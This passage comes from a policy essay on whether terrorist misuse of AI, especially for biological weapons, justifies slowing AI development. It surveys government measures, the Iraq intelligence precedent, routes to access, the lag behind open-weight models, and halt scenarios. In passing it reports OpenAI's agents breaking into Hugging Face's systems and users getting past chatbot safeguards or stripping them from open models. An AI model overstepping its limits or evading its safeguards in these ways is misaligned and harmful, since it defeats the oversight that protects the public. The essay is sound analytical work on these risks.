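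Carpenter and colleagues use the term "red line event" for a possible disaster whose expected cost would lead a regulator to ban or delay AI. They show that anxious estimators who exaggerate the risk could trigger a ban that the true risk would not justify. Their separation of roles helps only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. They also calculate that analysts who ignore imagined disasters will underestimate the risk, but this result assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. They acknowledge that estimates for a catastrophe that has not happened cannot be checked against reality.

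A decision-maker does not always need to settle the dispute to judge a safeguard. Righetti values each life at about $8.75 million, a figure from US government guidance. If, to use invented costs, a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and prevents a tenth of the deaths in the scenario where AI helps with the laboratory work and the planning, it pays for itself when the toll would otherwise exceed about 1,100 a year, just below the bottom of Righetti's range. A measure that costs $500 billion a year and removes the risk entirely pays for itself only if the toll would otherwise exceed about 57,000 a year, which is four times the median estimate but well inside the range. Only the case for the more expensive measure depends much on one's view of the tail.

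Righetti reaches a similar judgement about the model's scenarios, recommending targeted safeguards and comparing them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. That advice assumes AI does not go far beyond those scenarios. Someone who expects it to would need to argue for larger inputs, and can see from the model which ones.

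## Comparing government priorities with the evidence

Campaigners often cite government warnings about AI and terrorism as evidence that the danger is serious. The warnings deserve some weight because officials may have intelligence that the public has not seen. But governments also have other reasons for what they say about AI, above all competition with rivals. Their laws, spending and negotiations are a better guide than their speeches, and also show whether any government has treated the threat as a reason to slow AI development.

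### The United States

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Developers also had to hand over the results of any tests of whether their models made it easier for non-state actors, a category that includes terrorists, to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

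The lower threshold reflected the worry that a small specialised model might be as dangerous as a large general one. But computing power is a crude measure of that danger, because it doesn't show whether the training data included dangerous viruses. The order only required reporting and did not stop anyone from training a model. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

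Six months later his administration published *Winning the Race*, an AI Action Plan. Most of its recommendations were meant to speed up AI development by cutting regulation, building data centres and encouraging open-weight models. The plan addressed biological weapons at the very end, where it proposed testing frontier models for CBRN risks and requiring institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. A May 2025 order had already given officials 90 days to revise the government's screening rules, but they missed the deadline.

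The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does the testing. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the administration renamed it and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI works with companies through voluntary agreements. It also evaluates foreign models, and in September 2025 it published a comparison that rated China's DeepSeek unfavourably against American competitors on performance, cost and security. Such a study can reveal a real danger of misuse, but it also helps American companies sell their products.

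Two bills in Congress would go further. The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, introduced in the House in 2025, would require the Department of Homeland Security to report every year on how terrorist groups use AI. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit advanced models for government testing before release, covering both loss of control and use as weapons by adversaries. The Senate bill would restrict access to models, but neither bill would impose a general halt on training. Either bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

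### Bill Gates's letter to Congress

In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, published on December 4, 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposes seven steps for the new Congress to take in its first 100 days. According to Faisal (2026), in *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'*, Gates is worried about people misusing AI, not about machines turning against humanity.

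Only some of the steps address that worry. In the list in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026), the fifth step would have developers share safety evaluations before releasing a model, give regulators more powers and set up incident reporting. The seventh would strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, with an AI-based early-warning system. Most of the rest are about jobs, public services, children and how Congress works. Gates writes that he used to want all technology to advance "as fast as possible" and feels differently about AI. Yet no step in Stan's list, or in the one in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026), would directly limit the training of stronger models.

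Gates cites a September report from Anthropic as evidence. Faisal says that it described five instances of people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In one, a researcher spent weeks on experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. In another, a person used Claude to redesign toxins for a national programme while hiding their identity. These disturbing examples show that people do bring dangerous biology to public models. But neither involves a terrorist, and the people involved seem to have already had expertise or institutional backing. The examples are therefore better evidence about skilled users and governments than about the novices in Karnofsky's argument.

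Gates's complaint that responsibility for AI is scattered across the government may be more informative. He says this often leaves it unclear who leads the defence against bioterrorism. If he is right, the threat has not shaped federal priorities much, since a government that put it first would presumably have decided who was in charge.

### Britain, the European Union and American states

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would focus on risks with security implications, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and counter-terrorism.

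The institute went on studying both misuse and loss of control, although its new name suggested that the first had displaced the second. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. It tests models for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge and checks whether safeguards hold up. The government created the institute without legal powers, so it depends on companies agreeing to give it access.

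European law is stricter. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply and lists four such risks that every signatory must examine: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies either way, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break it.

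Signatories also promise to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. In principle, the danger of CBRN misuse could therefore stop development of a particular model in Europe. The promise resembles Karnofsky's if-then commitments more than a general slowdown, because it depends on what a company finds about its own model. It also leaves much of the judgement to the company.

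California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

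That definition would not cover a bomb-maker who used AI to repeat the Oklahoma City attack, which killed 168 people, because the model would have helped with an explosive and a human would have been in charge throughout. It would also exclude almost everything that former Boko Haram members described to Juelich. The legislature thus focused on the worst case and largely ignored the uses of AI for which there is evidence.

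The law accounts for uplift by excluding information that is publicly available in much the same form from another source. This exclusion is sensible, but it could leave out the time savings that concerned GAO.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Companies covered by SB 53 must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they can continue training stronger models.

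### China

Chinese officials were talking about terrorists and AI well before the talks with Washington. In October 2023 the government called on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2025, warns that AI could give extremists and terrorists the knowledge to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and so undermine existing controls on them. Western companies describe the risk in similar terms.

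The framework is guidance. China's binding rules on chatbots, in force since August 2023, instead prohibit content that promotes terrorism, in the same article that bans inciting people to overthrow the state. A developer can comply with such a rule by blocking propaganda, without addressing whether its model will help with a laboratory procedure. China has also promoted AI throughout the economy and published many of its best models as open weights, so it has evidently not held back AI development for fear of terrorists.

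### The US-China dialogue

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made perhaps the strongest official statement that terrorism was shaping policy. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the US and China would agree on best practices to make sure non-state actors "don't get a hold of these models". By his account, the purpose of the dialogue was to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals.

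China confirmed the dialogue, but according to the newsletter aisafetychina, its announcement gave no detail on what the talks would cover. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who said only that the dialogue would help AI "better contribute to the progress of human civilization". The two positions are compatible, since China's own framework names non-state misuse as a threat, but the claim that the talks were about such misuse comes from only one side.

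Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September for what China called the first session of the AI talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the American side proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump and Xi Jinping approved a channel for this in Washington a few days later, at a summit that otherwise produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

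On November 10 Bessent set out what he expected from the next round. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists an exchange of methods for testing models before release, ways to keep human judgement in command, and the alert channel. The aims it gives are to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The list does not mention terrorists. After the leaders met in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

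In May, the United States gave non-state misuse as its reason for the dialogue, but by November it was no longer named on the public agenda. It could still come up, since tests before release might check whether a model helps with biological weapons, and a government might use the channel to report that a terrorist group had obtained a powerful model. Nobody outside the talks can tell, because the governments have not said what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that China's public summary did not list the areas of work that Bessent described.

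According to Roytburg, Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that countries should start with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Such a treaty would bind governments, and it would affect terrorists only if governments then made companies and laboratories change what they do.

### Whether the threat drives policy

The table compares what governments have done about CBRN misuse with the legal force of each measure.

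| Government | Main response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 order | Developers report large models and test results | Binding until January 2025 |
| United States, 2025 Action Plan | Faster development, with model testing and DNA screening | Recommendations |
| United Kingdom | A public institute tests models | Companies cooperate voluntarily |
| European Union | Developers assess and reduce the risk, and hold back a model if it is unacceptable | Binding duties, with a voluntary code |
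| California | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Binding |
| China | Guidance on misuse, alongside rapid development | Framework not binding |

None of these governments has adopted a general slowdown in AI development because of terrorism. They considered the threat and chose other measures. They may have chosen badly, but their warnings do not strengthen the case for a halt.

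The timing in the United States also counts against the idea that the threat drives policy. When Biden signed his order in 2023, researchers had hardly begun to measure uplift. By the spring of 2025, a public model had outscored virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and Anthropic was about to tighten its safeguards because of biological risk. If evidence of the threat had determined federal duties, they should have grown over this period, but the government had just abolished its reporting rule. The change of president explains that much better than the evidence does. Duties did grow in Europe and California, although legislators there were responding to several dangers at once.

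Budgets offer limited evidence of the same priorities. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Britain had started its equivalent with £100 million. In 2022, Congress set aside $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States, partly to compete with China. These sums are not directly comparable, because chips have many uses and the institutes study many risks. Governments also fund biological defence outside their AI budgets. After the anthrax letters, for example, Congress approved $5.6 billion over ten years for drugs and vaccines against biological attacks. Fear of bioterrorism can lead governments to spend heavily, but most of that money went to defences that would be useful with or without AI.

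Competition with China has had a more visible influence. In the same May interview where he announced the talks, Bessent said that keeping America's lead was "of utmost importance" and that he did not want to stifle innovation (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he said the "biggest risk" for America on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). These statements are hard to reconcile with a policy that puts the terrorist threat first.

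Officials can sincerely worry about both terrorism and competition with China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* mentions a Wall Street Journal report of a standing effort inside the administration to monitor AI risks, from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse. Some measures address both concerns. Guarding a model's weights, for example, keeps them from terrorists and Chinese competitors. The concerns conflict when a measure would reduce the danger from terrorists but also reduce the country's lead. Trump has rejected one such measure, a mandatory slowdown.

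Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) named terrorist attacks aided by AI among the dangers that the United States and China share, but thought that competition between the two countries made substantial cooperation unlikely soon. Other governments suspect that safety is a pretext. Roytburg quotes Pakistan's warning to the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". She also points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily comply with the testing regime that OpenAI and Anthropic propose. A warning may be true despite such motives, but they are a reason to check it against trials and cases instead of relying on the status of the person who gives it.

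### Why misuse appeals to governments

Terrorist misuse fits into what governments already do. Terrorists are a familiar threat, and police forces, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories already exist to deal with them. Officials can warn about it without accusing the country's leading companies or its own AI programme. Rival powers can discuss it without admitting fault, because they share an interest in preventing a plague. The usual remedies, such as filters, secure model weights and screening of DNA orders, also allow AI development to continue.

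Loss of control is a more awkward threat than terrorism for a government that wants to speed up AI, because the companies it is trying to help would be the source of the danger, and one obvious remedy is to train stronger models more slowly. Officials also have less experience with it, since no ministry has spent decades working on the problem. This gives such a government a reason to talk about terrorists, although it does not prove that any particular official is doing so for that reason.

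Events since the summer of 2026 complicate this explanation, because even if misuse was the easier subject in May, it did not remain the dominant one for long. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which gave governments an actual case of AI acting outside its limits, while they still had no case of AI helping terrorists with a biological weapon. Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain "under human control". Bessent's November list also concerns control and accidents between states more than terrorists.

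Critics of the focus on CBRN say it crowds out attention to harms that are already happening. The clearest support comes from Britain, where ministers announced the new emphasis on security at the same time as the end of the institute's interest in bias. The gap in California's definition is another example, and it matches Brobst's complaint that companies neglect conventional attacks.

The objection is weaker as a general claim about policy, though, because legislatures can deal with several harms at once. California passed a law on AI companions for children in the same session as SB 53. The EU's AI Act covers discrimination as well as weapons, and Gates puts jobs and children alongside bioterrorism. Specialist staff are harder to share, since a biologist who spends a month testing a model for help with viruses cannot spend that month on other work. But few of the people who do such testing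 would otherwise have been studying bias in hiring.

### The Iraq precedent

Governments have overestimated the risk of terrorists obtaining chemical or biological weapons before. In October 2002, President George W. Bush said that Iraq could decide on any given day to give such a weapon to terrorists. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqis. American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had got rid of its stockpiles in the early 1990s, and the 9/11 Commission found no working partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

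The presidential commission that examined the intelligence in 2005 found that analysts had built new judgements on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. If a conclusion depends on five independent judgements, each 80 percent likely to be right, the chance that all five hold is only 33 percent, but an analyst who treats each as settled will feel sure of the conclusion. Someone could easily make the same mistake about AI and bioterrorism by reasoning from "the model passed a virology test" to "it can coach a novice" and then to "terrorists will use it". Laboratory trials have already shown that the first of these inferences is unreliable.

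Some American leaders also reasoned from the size of the possible disaster. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to respond as if it were certain that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, even if the chance was only 1 percent. It is reasonable to take a small chance of catastrophe seriously, but treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty multiplies the expected harm by 100, which can make almost any response look worthwhile.

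Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2003 that the administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction as its main reason for war with Iraq because it was the one everybody could accept. He said other reasons had mattered too. Officials may emphasise terrorist misuse of AI for a similar reason. Agreement among officials with different aims shows that an argument is useful to all of them, but not that it is right.

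The case for war also required evidence that invading would reduce the threat. In a letter to the Senate that October, the CIA judged that Iraq was refraining from terrorist attacks on the United States but might help terrorists carry one out if it faced an American invasion. So even someone who accepted that the weapons existed had reason to doubt that war would make an attack less likely.

The comparison between Iraq and AI fails in several ways. Outsiders could not inspect the secret intelligence on Iraq, and one of the main sources on its supposed mobile weapons laboratories had made his story up. Many people can put questions to a public AI model, and researchers have published trials with their methods and results. Companies keep some of their tests private and GAO withheld details of its own, but errors are still much easier to catch than they were in the Iraq intelligence.

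Whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was also a question about the present, which inspectors could settle by looking. They were in the country until shortly before the invasion and had found no stockpiles. Warnings about AI are mostly about what future models will make possible, so finding no AI-assisted biological attack today cannot refute them in the same way.

The Bush administration wanted to act against Iraq, which favoured alarming readings of the evidence. Political pressure is now largely the opposite, because the American and Chinese governments want to advance AI quickly, and this could lead them to play down the danger. An adviser who has learned from Iraq only to distrust alarm could therefore underestimate the threat.

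An unnecessary halt to AI development would also do far less harm than an invasion, though a government that lifted the halt could not recover the lost time. Even in the case of Iraq, the weak intelligence would have justified further inspections much more easily than it justified a war.

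## Tracing how advanced AI reaches terrorists

Stronger models add to the terrorist threat only if terrorists can use them. Terrorists might get access through an ordinary account, a downloaded copy, a stolen copy, a specialised biological tool or a friendly state. A halt on training would affect some of these routes much more than others. Its effect would also depend on timing, because an ability that only one or two companies' models have today may be in free, downloadable models within a year.

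### Five routes

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers often test their models without specifying which kind of attacker they mean, which makes the results hard to interpret. The attributes also help compare the routes to advanced AI, since almost anyone can use some routes and only a few groups could use others.

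An ordinary account requires the least of an attacker, who needs an internet connection, perhaps a subscription, and enough persistence to get past the safeguards. This route also has the best evidence, because GAO's investigators used it, and so did the former Boko Haram members whom Juelich interviewed. The AI company can still tighten its filters, ban the user or withdraw the model.

To misuse an open-weight model, attackers need a suitable computer and someone able to remove the safeguards. They don't have to remove the safeguards themselves if they find a copy that somebody else has already altered, like two of the models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. Zhang points out that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer update the filters, monitor how people use the model or take it back. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the Chinese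 company Moonshot did with hacking material in 2026, but it has to do so before release.

There is little evidence that terrorists use downloaded models. Former Boko Haram members mentioned DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, but trainers had set up accounts for the group, so its members were probably using online services. Other groups may have run models on their own computers without anyone noticing, but a group that gets what it wants from an ordinary account has no reason to do so. If companies made their safeguards much stronger, some of these users would presumably switch to downloaded models, and the safeguards would hold them back only until open-weight models were good enough for their purposes.

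Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would get its full abilities without waiting for a public release. Stealing them takes skilled hackers or an insider, and running the model takes powerful servers. Few terrorist groups have these, and no public case involves a terrorist group. More plausibly, a state or a criminal gang would steal the weights and copies would then spread. Experts at a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that many kinds of actor could adapt a stolen model. They also thought that security at many AI companies was closer to that of a university or a start-up than to what the value of the weights now requires.

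Specialised biological tools, which predict or design proteins and other biological structures, require more expertise to use. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they could enable entirely new capabilities, such as designing pathogens that resist existing drugs and vaccines. A trained scientist might exploit this, but a novice probably could not, since the tools do not teach laboratory work. The evidence so far comes from researchers' demonstrations, and there is no known terrorist use. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thought that biology models would pose "massive CBRN risks if they advance". A halt on only the largest training runs could miss these tools, because many need far less computing power than a frontier chatbot.

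A state could give terrorists a model, trained operators, and the laboratory and materials that a chatbot can't supply. The terrorists would need little except the state's trust. Kempkey and colleagues think AI capabilities will probably begin to spread through both traditional and new channels of transfer, but they consider the effect on biological terrorism particularly uncertain. A state would have strong reasons not to help with a contagious weapon, because it could infect the state's own people and other governments might trace it back to the state. Those reasons apply much less to drones or hacking.

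### Mistakes that could open the routes

Each route depends partly on decisions by people who do not want to help terrorists. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on October 15, 2026, examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the causes. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich end the paper with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen.

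Other research suggests that a developer might make such a mistake by publishing a model's weights after inadequate testing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers have no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. Better testing would only partly help. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

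Distributors include the websites that host model weights and the companies that rent out computers to run them. A website that hosts copies with the safeguards already removed saves attackers the work of removing them.

A government might check the wrong models. Under the White House's voluntary framework, officials review certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but the framework reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If that is right, officials are checking models that companies could still withdraw, but not open models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

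One careful developer cannot stop terrorists from getting advanced AI through open-weight models, because a competitor may publish a similar model a month later. Casper, who works on safeguards at MIT, is trying to make open-weight models safer. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models: Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable*, he warned that 2026 would be a very big year for these models and their risks.

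Falsifiable predictions are useful in this debate because many warnings about AI and terrorism are too vague to be proved wrong. If a forecaster said that the first major attacker would use an open-weight model, and the attacker used an ordinary account instead, everyone could see the mistake. But nobody can check predictions about how an attack will happen until one happens, so they are little help in judging whether an attack is likely. The predictions also concern cyber, biological and chemical attacks, not the conventional ones for which terrorists already use AI.

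### How far open models trail the frontier

For the open-weight route, the diffusion lag determines how long a dangerous ability stays behind safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures this lag using an index of ability that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier.

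This method favors open models. The researchers resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When they required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

Several other groups have estimated the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks, some public and some with questions that developers cannot see. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives an analyst's overall judgement. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also covers hacking, along with a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

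| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Interconnects | General, an analyst's judgement | 6–18 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
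| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |

The estimates do not show a clear trend. By AISI's measure, the lag in hacking used to be six to ten months and has since shrunk. But Epoch's measure of the general lag has grown slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to what a model could do for an attacker. Developers can tune a model to do well on public questions, but they won't have prepared it for the specific problem an attacker faces when an experiment fails. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. The furniture test is also relevant, because a model that coaches a novice has to work out from pictures what the person has done wrong. The best score on that test rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months.

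A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a leading closed model from February. Yet the American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The two findings are compatible because in April two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen.

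Evidence on biology is thinner and older. OpenAI tested how well its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b could troubleshoot laboratory problems relevant to biological risk before releasing it in August 2025. According to Zhang, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. But OpenAI made both models, so the comparison does not show how quickly a rival could have caught up.

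General benchmarks could therefore overstate or understate the lag for dangerous skills. The true lag may be longer because companies sometimes keep their strongest models private, and because a developer may filter dangerous material out of an open model's training data. It may be shorter because anyone with the weights can train the model further on a narrow subject. If the closed model refuses to help, the lag matters less to a terrorist than to a researcher, because a weaker open model could be the first one the terrorist can use.

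Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored higher on Epoch AI's index than any model in Active Site's laboratory trial, although its lead over the strongest, GPT-5, was within the margin of error. Anyone with the hardware to run it can therefore probably now get whatever help the novices in that trial got from AI.

Hardware adds a further delay. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as capable as the best models from six to 12 months earlier. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be longer. The models in that comparison had at most about 33 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Even at half a byte per parameter,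 its weights would fill the memory of more than 40 such cards. An attacker could rent the computers instead, but the rental company might notice.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks policymakers should plan for this spread instead of trying to prevent it indefinitely. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she responds to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that AI could help a group like Aum Shinrikyo do far more damage. They want to keep dangerous AI from such groups by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts that the danger is serious but thinks a permanent effort to block access would be ineffective and threaten people's freedom.

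The cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A rule aimed at the most advanced models can focus on a few companies with enormous computing clusters, but a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack. More people can build or run such a model every year, so to keep controlling access, a government would have to watch more and more of them. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

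Toner proposes instead using the "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread, to prepare for attackers who will soon have it. Preparations against biological attacks could include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks earlier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, arguing that controlling which AI systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also impedes beneficial uses.

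Governments can give defenders more time by delaying the spread of a dangerous capability or by forecasting it before it appears. If the capability took eight months to spread and forecasters gave four months' warning, for example, defenders would have a year. Toner therefore supports keeping new frontier models private for some months or years and running uplift trials that give early warning.

Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. Laboratory trials since then suggest this judgment was premature. An early warning is useful if governments act on it, but repeated ones may make officials less willing to respond.

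A more basic problem is that the buffer may be too short for defenders to adapt. The United States missed its own 90-day deadline for revising its rules on DNA screening, and revising rules is much easier than building the capacity to make vaccines quickly. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web, points out that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if AI advances very fast, if several new threats arrive at once, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much more dangerous, which would leave almost no buffer.

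Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. But Epoch AI also reports that a newer version, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, while users who had not yet received the fixes were still vulnerable.

### How much time a halt would buy

A halt to training could lengthen the buffer, shorten it or leave it unchanged. Suppose a dangerous capability would appear in a frontier model in month 12 and in open weights in month 20, so that the diffusion lag is eight months. Governments then impose a 12-month halt. To begin with, assume that:

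- terrorists can use the capability only once the weights are public;
- everyone the halt covers obeys it, makes no progress towards the capability while it lasts, and resumes at the old pace afterwards;
- open-weight developers publish a model as soon as they have trained it;
- developers outside the halt work at their usual speed and do not depend on the leaders.

| Halt | First appears | In open weights | Delay in open weights | Buffer |
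|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 20 | None | 8 months |
| All developers stop, months 6 to 18 | Month 24 | Month 32 | 12 months | 8 months |
| Only the leaders stop, months 6 to 18 | Month 20 | Month 20 | None | None |
| All developers stop, months 21 to 33 | Month 12 | Month 20 | None | 8 months |

If everyone stops development before month 12, the whole schedule moves back a year, but the buffer stays the same length. If the halt begins after the weights are public, it comes too late for this capability because copies are already out, though it could still delay more dangerous capabilities.

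If only the leading developers stop, the followers still reach the capability in month 20, but they are now the first to have it. The world learns of the capability just as terrorists become able to download it, so the halt removes the advance warning without delaying terrorists' access.

The timing of a halt matters even when every developer stops. If they all halted from month 14 to month 26, a closed model would already have the capability, but open-weight models would gain it in month 32 instead of month 20, extending the buffer from eight months to 20. Of these halts, this one gives defenders the most time to prepare for a danger they have already seen. It would require governments to recognise the capability within two months of its appearance and persuade every open-weight developer to stop.

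The results depend on the assumptions. Followers often learn from the leaders' published methods, and some train their models on the leaders' answers. If a halt by the leaders slowed the followers to half speed, the followers would reach the capability in month 26, six months later than without the halt. The leaders would reach it in month 24, leaving a buffer of two months. If research on paper and in small experiments continued during a universal halt and produced a third of the normal progress, the delay would fall from 12 months to eight.

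The assumption that terrorists must wait for open weights is especially doubtful, because GAO's test showed that people can get past the safeguards on leading chatbots, at least for conventional attacks. If terrorists could use the capability through an ordinary account in month 12, a halt by the leading companies alone would delay their access by eight months, until the followers published in month 20. Such a halt therefore delays terrorists more if the leading companies' safeguards are weak, and strengthening those safeguards would achieve some of the same delay.

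Even a successful halt only postpones the danger. By Righetti's median estimates, an AI that helped with both laboratory work and attack planning would add about 12,000 deaths a year. If the capability in the example had that effect, delaying it by 12 months would prevent one year of those deaths. The extra deaths would still begin a year later, unless people had used the time to build defences.

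## Judging proposals to slow or halt AI development

Several groups have asked companies or governments to slow or halt AI development. Their proposals range from a worldwide ban enforced by inspectors to a request for work on how a slowdown might be possible, though people often cite them together as if they all asked for the same thing. None of the groups gives terrorism as its main reason.

### What each proposal would stop

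In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the best-known early proposal as an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading lab paused.

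In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. The statement did not say who would enforce the ban.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about loss of control, worked out such details in a draft treaty the following month. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many, by outside estimates. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 top-end AI chips would have to keep it where inspectors could monitor it.

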